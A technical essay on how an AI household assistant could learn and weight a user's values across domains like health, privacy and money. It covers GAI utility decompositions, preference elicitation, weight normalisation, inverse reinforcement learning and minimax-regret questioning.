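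A single correction fixes all of these errors. With $h$ and $p$ equal to 1 when health is good and privacy is kept, and 0 otherwise,

$$u = 60h + 50p - 10hp$$

The −10 is the interaction, which makes privacy worth 50 when the user is ill and 40 when they are well. This matches the earlier case of someone who minds sharing heart-rate readings much more after a diagnosis.

Interactions can also be positive. Bacchus and Grove give an agent a utility of 5 for being healthy and wealthy, 2 for health alone, 1 for wealth alone and 0 for neither. An even chance of having both or neither is worth 2.5, while a lottery that gives each of the four outcomes a 25% chance is worth 2. An assistant that learned the value of health without wealth, and of wealth without health, would add them up to 3. It would then reject a plan that sacrifices 4 units of utility to achieve both, even though having both is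 worth 5.

If each domain is utility independent of all the others, the formula may need a constant for every combination of domains, which is 7 constants for three domains and 1,023 for ten. Bacchus and Grove report that under the stronger condition that every combination of domains is utility independent of the rest, utility must be either a sum or a product of one function per domain, plus a constant.

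The test also depends on people answering questions about gambles consistently, and often they don't. Boutilier's lecture includes an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that threatens 600 people. Given a choice between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. When the same options were described as 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, 78% chose the gamble. Builders should therefore ask about each pair of lotteries in several wordings before concluding that two domains interact.

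Even consistent answers have more than one explanation, because utility measured this way includes the user's attitude to risk. The user may prefer the second lottery only because it rules out losing everything at once. Simply adding the utilities from each domain would still be wrong for an assistant whose decisions have uncertain results, but one such choice is weak evidence that the user cares less about privacy when they are well.

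### Adding up overlapping groups

When a plain sum fails, the builders can often still add up something larger than single domains. Under generalized additive independence (GAI), utility is a sum of smaller functions, each over a small group of features, and the groups may overlap:

$$u(x) = u_1(x_{I_1}) + u_2(x_{I_2}) + \dots + u_m(x_{I_m})$$

$I_j$ lists the features in group $j$, and $x_{I_j}$ is the part of the outcome that they describe. The economist Peter Fishburn proved that utility has this form exactly when the person is indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same probabilities to the outcomes within each group. This is the lottery test applied to groups instead of single domains. A group can include features from different domains, so health and privacy can interact while the thermostat setting is valued separately.

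A utility function takes far fewer numbers to specify when features interact only in small groups. Ten features with five levels each have 9,765,625 combinations, and a table with no structure needs a utility for every one. If the features form a chain and each interacts only with its neighbours, the function needs just nine pairwise tables, or 9 × 25 = 225 numbers, compared with 50 for a plain sum over single features.

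The overlaps need some care. Suppose the assistant has one group for health and privacy and another for privacy and the insurance premium, and that the four utilities above describe a user who pays a high premium. For a user in bad health, a low premium adds 20 points if they have lost their privacy but only 15 if they have kept it, perhaps because a high premium is harder to accept when the insurer worked it out from the user's own data. The utility of good health, privacy and a low premium is then

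$$\underbrace{100}_{\text{good, kept, high}} + \underbrace{65}_{\text{bad, kept, low}} - \underbrace{50}_{\text{bad, kept, high}} = 115$$

Without the subtraction, the total would be 165 and privacy would count twice, once in each group.

The overlap also makes single entries in a group's table meaningless. The builders could add 30 to every entry in the health table where the user keeps their privacy, and subtract 30 from the matching entries in the premium table, without changing any total. But the entry for bad health with privacy kept would rise from 50 to 80, above the 60 for good health with privacy lost. A doctor who filled in the health table without knowing what was in the premium table could not tell which version was right.

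One way around this is to ask only about complete outcomes, as Gonzales and Perny do in *GAI Networks for Utility Elicitation* (2004). But people find it hard to compare outcomes that differ in more than a handful of features. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2005) shows that most of the questions can be local if they hold the right features fixed. For each group, these features are called the conditioning set, and they include every feature outside the group that shares another group with one of its members.

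Suppose the groups are {health, privacy}, {privacy, premium} and {premium, savings}. A question about health and privacy can leave out savings but has to fix the premium, which shares a group with privacy. A question about privacy and the premium has to fix both health and savings.

With a high premium as the default, the assistant might ask, "Assuming you still pay the high premium, imagine a gamble that gives you either good health with privacy or neither. What chance of getting both would make the gamble as good to you as certain good health without privacy?" The user's answer should be 60%, because 0.6 × 100 = 60. Braziunas and Boutilier prove that this answer stays the same whatever the state of the remaining features, as long as the conditioning set stays at its default levels. A yes-or-no question about whether the user would take a gamble with a stated probability is easier to answer.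 Putting the groups on one scale still requires questions about complete outcomes, usually two for each group.

Braziunas and Boutilier tried the method on a car-rental problem with 26 features and 61,917,364,224 possible configurations. Grouping the features into 13 sets of at most five reduced this to 378 numbers. They simulated customers by sampling utility functions, and the program chose the question whose answer would improve its recommendation most on average. After 50 yes-or-no questions, the loss from recommending the wrong car had fallen by at least half. A hundred random questions reduced it by at most 20%. Choosing a question took about a second, which is fast enough for a conversation.

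These simulated customers never contradicted themselves, and Braziunas and Boutilier left studies with real users for later. The researchers also took the groups as given, here and in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2007). If the builders put health and privacy in separate groups that share no features, the total will be wrong even though the local questions produce precise answers.

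### Learning the groups from data

Learners that each work on a single domain cannot detect an interaction between domains. In the example, the health learner's data contains utilities of 0 and 60, and the privacy learner's data contains 0 and 50. The interaction appears only in the fourth outcome, where the user has both health and privacy, so detecting it requires judgements of outcomes in which both domains change.

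An early paper, *Utilities as Random Variables*, uses a database of many people's utilities to search for a grouping of features that fits them well. This could help a company that serves many households, although a new user may have an interaction between features that few other people share. *Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings*, by Bigot, Fargier and colleagues, gives an algorithm that learns from rankings. Its running time stays manageable as features are added, provided that the builders know an upper limit on the size of the groups.

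Herin, Perny and Sokolovska (2024) drop that limit in *Learning GAI-Decomposable Utility Models for Multiattribute Decision Making*. They first remove the ambiguity that lets value move from one group to another. Their method splits utility into an overall average, an effect for each feature, an effect for each pair and so on. Every effect must average zero over each of its features, and only one split satisfies this. In the health and privacy example, the average is 52.5, health moves it up or down by 27.5, privacy by 22.5, and their interaction by 2.5.

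Herin and colleagues then give every possible group a weight and fit the weights to a set of examples, each pairing an outcome with the person's overall rating. To keep the model simple, a penalty on the total weight pushes most weights to zero, leaving only the groups the data support. But the penalty can also remove a weak interaction that matters. In the health and privacy example, the interaction explains only about 0.5% of the variation in utility. Without it, the assistant would value recovery at 55 for everyone and recommend the 52-point treatment to the wrong users.

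In simulations, the method found interactions among several features from little data. Herin and colleagues built one utility function in which all six features interacted together. From 70 noisy ratings, their method predicted new ratings with about a sixth of the error of a plain sum. With ten features and 140 ratings, it found groups of interacting features of roughly the right size, but when the true groups had up to four features, about 20% of the groups it reported were false.

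They also tested it on six real datasets. The errors below are the average distance between predicted and actual values on examples the model had not seen.

| What the model predicts | Features | Error of a plain sum | Error with learned groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' ratings of job candidates | 4 | 0.083 | 0.084 |
| Students' ratings of lecturers | 4 | 0.232 | 0.124 |
| A decision-maker's judgements of applicants | 4 | 0.201 | 0.047 |
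| Quality ratings of cities | 5 | 0.049 | 0.051 |
| Computer processor performance | 6 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Car fuel consumption | 7 | 0.056 | 0.052 |

Processor performance and fuel consumption are physical measurements, so only four of the datasets concern people's values. Interactions made a large difference in two of these, and a plain sum did just as well in the other two. Four datasets are too few to estimate how common interactions are, but they are enough to show that builders should test for them in each case.

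These datasets have at most seven features. Because $n$ features can form $2^n - 1$ groups, seven features give 127 groups, while the 26 features of the car-rental problem give about 67 million. Herin and colleagues suggest limiting the size of the groups or using a faster way of fitting the weights. In a follow-up, *Online Learning of Capacity-Based Preference Models* (2024), they use a related kind of model that gives a weight to every subset of criteria, and they learn it from examples that arrive one at a time. An assistant that gets to know its user gradually would need to learn in a similar way.

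### The philosophical case against adding values

Philosophers have argued for more than a century that values don't just add up. Moore (1903), in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica*, claims that the value of a certain kind of whole, which he calls an organic unity, "bears no regular proportion to the sum of the values of its parts". His example is being conscious of a beautiful object. This is worth a great deal, even though the object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it, and being conscious of something is often worth very little. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, similarly asks whether the value of a life is just the sum of the values of its days.

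*The additive fallacy* (Kagan, 1988) objects to a common style of argument that adds up the contributions of separate moral factors. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) illustrates this style with a pair of cases from James Rachels. In one, a man drowns his cousin. In the other, a man sets out to drown his cousin, finds him already drowning and lets him die. The two seem equally bad, so Rachels concludes that the difference between killing and letting die cannot matter in euthanasia either. Kagan replies that this follows only if a factor makes the same contribution in every case. A learner makes the same assumption if it measures what privacy is worth when a user is ill and then applies the result to users who are well.

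Brown also discusses a view he attributes to Kant, on which happiness makes things better when a person is virtuous and worse when they are vicious. In his example, happiness raises the value of a virtuous person's life from 4 to 6 and lowers the value of a vicious person's life from 2 to 0. Even preferential independence fails here, so someone who learned about happiness only from virtuous people would wrongly conclude that it also adds value to a vicious person's life.

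Jonathan Dancy's holism about reasons allows for this kind of reversal in general. It holds that a consideration that favours an action in one situation can be irrelevant in another, or even count against the action. For example, the fact that a message would cheer someone up is usually a reason to send it, but not if it would do so by humiliating a colleague.

The history of an outcome can matter as well. In *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, Dancy discusses Derek Parfit's view of inequality that arises through "mere addition", when extra people with worthwhile lives come to exist and nobody else is affected. Parfit calls this inequality a bad feature but denies that it makes the outcome worse, and Dancy asks how both can be true. The assistant's features could also leave out history. An insurer may hold the same heart-rate readings because the user agreed to share them or because someone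 stole them, and a function based only on who holds the data gives both cases the same score.

Moore insists that a part keeps exactly the same value inside a whole, and that the whole adds or subtracts value of its own. A holist thinks the part's own contribution changes. In the example, Moore could say that health is worth 60, privacy is worth 50 and having both subtracts 10. The holist could say that privacy is worth 50 to someone who is ill and 40 to someone who is well. Both descriptions give $60h + 50p - 10hp$, so the assistant would make the same choices under either.

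### How far the builders can model interactions

The natural reply to these philosophers is that interactions are no obstacle to learning values, because builders can include them in the model or redraw the domains until the values add up. Brown proves that a version of the second option always works. Whatever values someone gives to complete outcomes, some division into parts makes those values a sum. For the health and privacy example, his construction gives these four parts:

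| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| The user does not have both good health and privacy | −30 |
| The user does not have good health with privacy lost | 10 |
| The user does not have bad health with privacy kept | 20 |
| The user does not have bad health with privacy lost | 70 |

A user with good health and privacy satisfies the last three, so this outcome comes to 10 + 20 + 70 = 100. The other outcomes come to 60, 50 and 0 in the same way.

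But nobody could learn these parts one at a time, because each mentions both health and privacy, and its value can only be worked out from the values of all four complete outcomes. Brown considers the objection that this is cheating, because the values of the parts ought to explain the value of the whole. He answers that he is only asking whether the totals can match. That is a fair answer for his purposes, but anyone building an AI to learn values in pieces needs to know the value of each piece before knowing the total.

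Brown's account also explains why local questions are hard to ask. He calls a part incomplete if it can't exist without being part of something more specific. Good health is incomplete because anyone in good health also has some amount of privacy and money. When the assistant asks how much good health is worth, the user has to imagine the rest, and two users may imagine different things. Braziunas and Boutilier solve this by using default levels to specify what the user should imagine.

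A less drastic way to redraw the domains is to merge the ones that interact. Merging health and privacy in the example creates a single domain with four outcomes, which is easy to learn. Realistic domains are much bigger. If health and privacy have ten features each, with three levels per feature, a full table for each has 59,049 entries, while the merged table has about 3.5 billion. If the merged domain also interacts with money, the builders have to merge again, and they are soon learning all of the user's values at once.

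Overlapping groups avoid most of this burden by merging only the features that interact. But Braziunas and Boutilier (2006), in *Preference Elicitation and Generalized Additive Utility*, accept that the added flexibility makes questioning people much more complicated. It also makes the best option harder to find. *Decomposition Strategies for Constructive Preference Elicitation* (2017) notes that a system can choose the best version of each part separately and combine them when the parts share no features. If the parts overlap, the system has to search through combinations, and Dubus and colleagues point out that the size of each group's table is the number of possible combinations of its features' levels.

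The number of values to learn is an unreliable guide to whether learning is still local. Suppose that one of the ten five-level features, a serious diagnosis, interacts with each of the other nine, which don't interact among themselves. The model then has nine interacting pairs and needs 225 numbers, the same as the chain. But a question about any of these pairs has to hold all eight other features fixed, whereas in the chain it has to hold at most two fixed.

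The builders can still ask about some features separately if they treat each diagnosis as its own case. Bacchus and Grove note that features which fail additive independence may satisfy it once some other feature is fixed. For a given diagnosis, the values of the other nine features add up, so the assistant can ask about privacy or money alone. To compare life under one diagnosis with life under another, it still has to ask about all the features at once. The user would also have to answer questions about illnesses they have never had, and people may be poor judges of how much they would care about privacy if they had one.

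Features like this are probably common in a home. Whether the user consented, who else is in the room and whether there is an emergency could each change the value of almost anything the assistant does. If builders know about such a feature, they can learn the domains separately at each of its levels. But with three such features at four levels each, they would need 64 sets of local utilities, and the user would rarely or never have been in most of those situations.

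Holism allows for a worse case, in which any feature might interact with any other in ways nobody has listed. If most everyday decisions were like this, every group would have to contain every feature. A plain sum fitted the two human-judgement datasets well, which suggests that some everyday decisions are not, though both datasets had only four or five features that someone had already chosen. A first check of the household assistant's three domains could take as few as three lottery comparisons, one for each pair. The builders can repeat the comparisons when the user is well and when they are ill, or with and without savings, before deciding which domains the assistant can safely learn separately.

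## Deciding how much each domain counts

Suppose the household assistant's three domains pass the lottery test, so that the user's utility is a weighted sum of three local utilities. The builders still have to find the weights. They can't calculate them from the local utilities alone, because each utility's unit is arbitrary.

### Why separately learned scores have no common scale

Reward models seem to avoid this problem, because the Bradley–Terry model ties every score difference to a probability. If a share $p$ of the judges prefer option A to option B, the difference is

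$$r(A) - r(B) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose 90% of doctors prefer one diet to another, and 60% of privacy specialists prefer one doorbell camera to another. The health model learns a score difference of 2.20 between the diets, and the privacy model learns a score difference of 0.41 between the cameras. Adding the two models' scores then gives the choice of diet more than five times as much weight as the choice of camera.

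The gap may reflect only noisier judges. Let $\Delta u$ be how much the difference between two options really matters, and $\beta$ how reliably the judges notice it:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,\Delta u}}$$

We can estimate the product $\beta\,\Delta u$ from the judgements, but not either factor alone. Perhaps the diets and the cameras matter equally to the user, and the specialists disagreed because the cameras' privacy policies are hard to read. More comparisons would make the 0.41 more precise but wouldn't show whether this explanation is right.

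Better judges would not solve the problem either. Nearly everyone would rather pay €49 than €50 for the same thing. If 99% of judges choose the lower price, the money model learns a difference of 4.60 for a single euro, more than twice the difference between the two diets. Agreement among judges shows how easy it is to tell which option is better, which can be easy even when the difference hardly matters.

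### Asking the user to trade one range against another

Decision analysts often find weights by asking about swings, which are changes from the worst level in a domain to the best. For the household assistant, the builders might fix these ranges:

| Domain | Worst level | Best level | Points from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Constant back pain | No back pain | 100 |
| Money | Nothing saved this year | €2,000 saved this year | 50 |
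| Privacy | The insurer has all the heart-rate readings | The insurer has none of them | 25 |

The user imagines all three domains at their worst and chooses which one they would improve first. That swing gets 100 points, and the user scores the others against it. Dividing each score by the total of 175 gives weights of about 0.57 for health, 0.29 for money and 0.14 for privacy. The builders also rescale each local utility to run from 0 to 1 over the same range. If every euro counts equally, saving €1,200 is worth 0.6 × 50 = 30 points. Keeping the readings private is worth only 25, so the assistant would give up that privacy to save €1,200.

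These weights are valid only for the ranges used to set them. If the builders extend the money range to €4,000, the user should give money 100 points, because the swing is twice as large. But Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found in 1993 that people adjust their weights too little when a range changes. If the user still gave money 50 points, €1,200 would be worth only 15 points, and the assistant would turn down a deal it had accepted before. Asking "How important is money to you?" is worse, because each user has to guess the range.

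Braziunas and Boutilier define the weights more formally in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*. The weight of domain $i$ is

$$\lambda_i = u(x^{\top_i}) - u(x^{\perp_i})$$

where $x^{\top_i}$ is the outcome with domain $i$ at its best and everything else at a default level, and $x^{\perp_i}$ is the same outcome with domain $i$ at its worst. To find the utility of either outcome, the assistant asks what chance of getting the best of everything, rather than the worst of everything, would be equally good. If the default is the worst outcome, one such question per domain is enough.

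If the worst outcome is the default and utility runs from 0 to 1, the weights in a plain sum must add up to 1, so the builders can check the model by adding them up. In the earlier example of health and privacy, good health alone was worth 60 points out of 100 and privacy alone was worth 50, so the weights are 0.6 and 0.5. They add up to 1.1, and the extra 0.1 is the interaction between the two domains. A user who answers inconsistently could produce the same total by accident, so the builders should repeat the questions before changing the model.

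Swing questions still require the user to imagine unfamiliar situations. Someone who has never had constant back pain may badly misjudge how much they would give to be rid of it.

### Setting the weights by formula

The builders could avoid these questions by normalising the local utilities. Range normalisation divides each utility by the difference between its best and worst values, so every domain's full range counts equally. If wallpaper were a domain, the difference between the best and worst wallpaper would count as much as the difference between the best and worst health.

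Extreme outcomes distort this method. Suppose the worst illness the builders have included is a week of flu, at 10 points below full health on the original scale. After normalisation, the flu counts as a loss of 1. If the builders then add a stroke at 1,000 points below full health, the flu counts as a loss of only 0.01, and the assistant might neglect flu vaccinations.

Variance normalisation instead divides each local utility by its standard deviation, which measures how much it typically varies across a set of options. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord defend this method for combining moral theories that have no common scale, because they think it gives each theory equal influence. It works less well for a person's domains, which there is no reason to weight equally. The weights also depend on how often each outcome occurs. Suppose the user's coffee is bad on half of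 all days, and their newspaper fails to arrive on one day in a hundred. If each domain scores 1 when things go well and 0 when they don't, the standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.1. After normalisation, good coffee is worth 2 and the newspaper's arrival is worth about 10.

If the rare event were a severe allergic reaction instead of a missing newspaper, the formula would also value avoiding it at about 10. The formula uses how often something varies, which is not evidence of how much it matters.

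### How splitting a domain raises its weight

Any method that weights domains equally also depends on where the builders draw the boundaries. If health is one of three domains, it gets a third of the weight. If the builders split health into diet and exercise, those two of the four domains get half the weight, although the user's values haven't changed.

Asking people for the weights does not reliably prevent this. In 1988, Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt asked people to weight three objectives described by three to six attributes in total. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives with more detailed descriptions. Consistent weights for an objective's parts would have added up to the same total however finely the researchers divided it.

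A household assistant is particularly prone to this bias because its builders will probably split a domain into the most parts where they have the most data. A fitness watch can report sleep, steps, heart rate and exercise, while privacy might be a single number. The builders can ask the user to weight a swing in all the parts of health together, then divide that weight among the parts, so that adding parts doesn't increase the total. But a user who has just answered twenty questions about sleep may still overestimate how much health matters to them, so the builders should also ask for the weights with the parts grouped differently and compare the totals.

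### Inferring weights from choices

An AI can also infer the weights from the user's choices. If a user refuses a €5 discount in exchange for their heart-rate readings but accepts €20, keeping the readings private is worth between €5 and €20 to them. The AI can combine many such choices by finding the weights that best predict them.

Learning the weights from the user's choices can also correct mismatched scales. If the privacy scores are five times too small because the judges were unreliable, a weight five times larger makes up for it. The method assumes that the user's choices reflect their values, which is doubtful when they accept a website's default settings without reading them.

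Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues test this approach in the second stage of their method. In the first stage, which learns what each value means, experts give a number between 0 and 1 for how much better one course of action is than another on a single value. A network then learns scores that reproduce these numbers through the Bradley–Terry formula. The formula here gives the strength of a preference instead of the share of judges who agree, so the scale of the scores no longer depends on how unreliable the judges are.

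Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if the network fits the numbers perfectly and a chain of comparisons connects all the examples, the learned scores differ from the true ones only by a constant, which does not affect any choice. Multiplying the scores for all the values by the same positive factor does not affect choices either, but multiplying the scores for only one value does.

The experts therefore have to use the same scale. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that people who can't give such precise numbers could rate each example from 1 to some maximum. But if the health experts used a ten-point scale and the privacy experts a five-point one, differences in health would be about twice as large as comparable differences in privacy. The weights learned in the second stage could compensate for this, but a small weight on health would then no longer mean that the user cares little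 about it.

The second stage uses inverse reinforcement learning. The learner starts with arbitrary weights and works out how an agent with those weights would behave. It then compares how often this agent and the real one take each action in each situation, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

In one test, simulated firefighters balance professionalism, which means following good practice, against proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible whatever the danger. The method recovered every agent's weights to within 0.002. In another, simulated drivers choose routes through 714 road segments based on part of Shanghai's road network, and care about fuel, comfort and time. The learned weights reproduced the drivers' routes but were sometimes wrong:

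| True weights (fuel, comfort, time) | Learned weights | True total for fuel and time | Learned total | Correct preferences between random trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.13, 0.70, 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.41, 0.02, 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 98.1% |

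Faster roads in this network also use less fuel, so the two values usually favour the same route. The learner can therefore estimate the combined weight of fuel and time from the drivers' behaviour much more accurately than it can estimate each weight separately. In the first row, it gives fuel a weight of 0.15 for a driver who doesn't care about fuel. This error does no harm on these roads, but it could lead to the wrong route in a city where the fast roads used more fuel. The household assistant would have the same problem with a user who cooks at home, because doing so is both healthier and cheaper than eating out. To learn which of the two the user cares about, the assistant would need to see how they choose when the healthy meal is expensive.

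These tests were easier than real life because the simulated agents always followed a weighted sum and the learner had access to their complete behaviour instead of a limited sample. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also point out that weights may depend on context. A driver might usually want to save time but care more about sustainability in densely populated areas.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to many agents at once. The algorithm learns one shared meaning for each value and sorts the agents into groups with similar weights. It repeatedly assigns each agent to the group whose weights best predict its preferences, then updates the weights and the shared meanings. It also collects feedback from the agents on behaviour that its current policies produce,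 which is the kind of behaviour it is likely to recommend.

In a firefighter test with 15 simulated agents, this method predicted 96.8% of preferences correctly, compared with 92.2% for an existing algorithm. In a driving test with 28 agents, it predicted 90.8%, compared with 89.0% for the existing algorithm and 77.1% for an earlier version that did not ask questions during learning. The method has trouble with fine distinctions. The drivers had 14 different sets of weights, but it sorted them into only four to six groups. A company could start each new household with the weights of a similar group, but it would have to keep learning from users to find out how they differ from that group.

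### When people refuse to trade

Strict priority avoids the scale problem. The assistant compares plans on health first, uses privacy only to break ties, and considers money last. But two plans rarely tie on health, so the other domains would hardly ever matter. The assistant would spend the user's entire savings to reduce their risk of a cold by a hundredth of a percentage point. The builders could limit the priority to cases where health is below some acceptable level, but choosing that level means deciding how to trade health against money.

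People sometimes talk as if certain values had strict priority. The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses "taboo trade-off" for a choice between a sacred value, such as a human life, and an ordinary one, such as money. In a study from 2000, he and his colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could either pay for a child's life-saving transplant or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. People disapproved if he chose the other needs. They also thought less of him if he saved the child after long deliberation than if he decided quickly. When he had to choose between the lives of two children, which Tetlock calls a tragic trade-off, long deliberation made people think better of him.

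Swing questions and learning from choices both have a problem when users refuse to trade one value for another. A user asked what discount would persuade them to share their child's medical records may find the question offensive. If the user refuses every offer and the assistant counts each refusal as an ordinary choice, the best-fitting weight on privacy relative to money grows without limit, because a higher weight always predicts the refusals slightly better. The assistant might then pay any amount to stop a shop's camera from filming the user for a minute.

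One reply is that everyone trades sacred values for money in practice, for instance by buying a car without the most expensive safety features, so the assistant should ignore the refusals and learn from behaviour. Tetlock's work gives this some support, because people accept taboo trade-offs more easily when someone redescribes them, such as by pointing out that the money would save other patients. But the new description may have changed what people want rather than revealed it. The builders could treat a refusal as a limit on what the assistant may do, such as never selling the child's records, and leave it out of the data used to set the weights so that it doesn't distort every other decision about privacy.

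### Letting preferences about preferences set the weights

Users may also disagree with their own weights. Someone who shops online late at night might wish they cared less about shopping, and an assistant that learned only from their purchases would give shopping too much weight. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, has proposed a research agenda in which such wishes help set the weights.

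Armstrong starts with partial preferences, which compare two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. He locates them in the mental models people use when they think about a situation, because behaviour alone can't establish what someone prefers. Each partial preference has a weight, which is how strongly the person feels it. The system would find them by asking short hypothetical questions that disturb the person's thinking as little as possible. It would then turn them into a single utility function in several steps:

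1. It groups similar partial preferences and extends each group to cover all situations. A fear of walking down a particular alley might become a general aversion to violence.
2. It puts the groups on a common scale and adds them up according to their weights.
3. It combines the person's preferences about their own preferences in the same way, and uses the result to raise or lower the weights from the previous step.
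4. It checks the result against broader standards that are hard to express as ordinary preferences, such as avoiding disasters.

Suppose the user's late-night shopping has a weight of 3 and their wish to save has a weight of 2. If their wish to be less impulsive halves the weight on shopping, saving outweighs shopping by 2 to 1.5. But preferences about preferences don't automatically override other preferences. A vague wish to follow some rule of conduct need not outweigh a strong love for a particular person. Armstrong also considers using a smoothed minimum instead of a sum for preferences about what kind of person someone wants to be. The lowest score would then dominate, so being very generous could not make up for being dishonest.

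The agenda leaves the scale problem largely open. Armstrong suggests either finding a principled way to normalise or using the trade-offs people already make in their mental models, but both have the difficulties described above. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences. After working through the example, Armstrong thought there might be a cleaner way to combine those preferences.

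Charlie Steiner, who also works on value learning, sympathises with the aim but criticises the method. He compares it to early image recognition, where researchers designed features by hand until larger models with more computing power did better without them. He thinks Armstrong's proposal is mostly a list of hand-designed parts, and that it may be better to leave some of the details to a large model. His warning is reasonable, but the comparison is imperfect because researchers could check an image classifier against correct labels, and nobody has a list of correct weights for a person's values.

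Steiner's objection to the third step is more serious. He argues that people often give advice about how to reason about values that would be disastrous if a system acted on it. The procedure also collects isolated answers without building a model of the whole person that could reveal when an answer makes no sense. For example, a user might sincerely say that health should always come first. Using this as a rule for setting weights would create the same problem as strict priority, so the assistant would need to show the user what the rule implies in particular cases before adopting it.

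### Measuring how language models rank values

If the builders use a language model for the assistant, training will already have given it priorities, which may not match the weights they found for the user. Liu and colleagues (2026) developed ConflictScope to measure such priorities. It takes a list of values and generates scenarios in which two of them conflict, each with a message from an imagined user. It then classifies the tested model's reply by which value it supports, and ranks the values based on many such replies.

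*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that models prioritise values differently in multiple-choice questions and open-ended replies. In open-ended replies, models gave less support to protective values such as harmlessness and more to personal ones such as the user's autonomy. Adding a detailed ranking to the models' standing instructions brought their behaviour 14% closer to that ranking. The builders should test what the assistant does when values conflict in conversation, because its multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide.

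Schwartz's ten values form 45 pairs that could conflict. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) narrows these to 12 by taking pairs from opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, such as power and universalism, where the theory expects the sharpest conflicts. A household assistant might need to be tested on other pairs, such as power and security, which cover most of wealth and health but are not opposites on the circle.

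A ranking is also less informative than weights. An assistant that ranks privacy above money might still accept a small loss of privacy for a large sum, and the ranking does not show how large the sum must be. The ranking also depends on the scenarios. If most of them set a serious loss of privacy against a few euros, privacy will rank first even for a model that cares a lot about money. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* also describes work by Mazeika and colleagues that fits utilities to a model's choices between outcomes. These utilities show how strongly the model prefers one outcome to another, as well as the order. This method, like others that use choices, needs outcomes with different amounts at stake in each domain.

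### Choosing what to learn next

The domain with the largest weight isn't always the one the assistant should learn about next. If the user cares a lot about health but every available plan affects it equally, asking more about health won't improve the decision.

*Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* gives a way to choose the next question without assigning probabilities to the possible weights. The regret of choosing plan $x$ is how much better some other plan $x'$ would have been for the user. Since the assistant is unsure of the weights $w$, it considers the worst case among all the weights $W$ that fit the user's answers so far:

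$$\mathrm{MR}(x) = \max_{x'}\,\max_{w \in W}\,\big[U_w(x') - U_w(x)\big]$$

It then recommends the plan with the smallest maximum regret. Suppose that the insurer also offers a smaller discount for sharing step counts only. Set the weight on health to 1, and say that the user's answers put the weight on privacy between 0.5 and 2 and the weight on money between 0.5 and 1.5:

| Plan | Health | Privacy | Money | Maximum regret |
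|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the full offer | +0.5 | −3 | +4 | 3.5 |
| Share step counts only | +0.5 | −1 | +1.5 | 2.75 |
| Decline both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The assistant recommends sharing only step counts. In the worst case for this recommendation, privacy has a weight of 0.5 and money a weight of 1.5, so the full offer would be worth 5 to the user and the recommended plan only 2.25.

To choose a question, the assistant looks at the recommended plan and the alternative responsible for its maximum regret. For each uncertain weight, it multiplies the difference between these two plans in that domain by half the remaining range of the weight:

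- **Privacy:** 2 × 1.5 / 2 = 1.5
- **Money:** 2.5 × 1 / 2 = 1.25

Although the plans differ more in money than in privacy, the assistant asks about privacy because it is less certain of that weight. Its question shows whether the weight is above or below 1.25, the middle of the range. If the weight is above 1.25, the assistant still recommends sharing step counts, and if the weight is below 1.25, the assistant switches to the full offer. The maximum regret falls to 1.25 either way. A similar question about money would have left the maximum regret at 1.5.

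Braziunas and Boutilier use the same idea to decide whether to ask about features within one group or to ask for comparisons of complete outcomes. They tested it with simulated users on the car-rental problem and on a database of 186 apartments. In the car-rental problem, maximum regret fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions, even with most strategies that asked only about features within a group. Simple comparisons, which people find easier than gambles, worked well for about the first ten questions. But only the strategies that also asked about complete outcomes reduced regret to zero.

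This is encouraging for learning one domain at a time, because it suggests that a program can learn most of what it needs from local questions. However, the program began with some limits on how much each group could count, so the local strategies started with some information about the weights. Braziunas and Boutilier also left for later the question of how to balance the value of an answer against the effort it takes.

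A method that considers only the worst case can also waste questions on weights that are possible but very unlikely. When the builders have good data on other users, a method that uses probabilities will often need fewer questions.

In both approaches, the assistant chooses questions that help with the decisions it currently faces. If every plan it compares for a year has the same effect on privacy, it won't ask about privacy that year, and it will have no evidence of how much the user values privacy when someone offers them a free doorbell camera. The builders can add imagined offers to the list of plans so that the assistant asks about privacy earlier, but the user then has to answer questions about decisions they may never face.

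## Predicting values in a domain without evidence

Someone may offer the user a free doorbell camera before the household assistant has seen them make a single choice about privacy. The assistant then has no local utility for privacy, so a weight would have nothing to multiply. Whatever it recommends has to come from what it knows about the user's health and money. (Training in one domain can also change how a model itself behaves in others, as *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports for health and *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) for 66 values, but that is different from knowing more about the user.)

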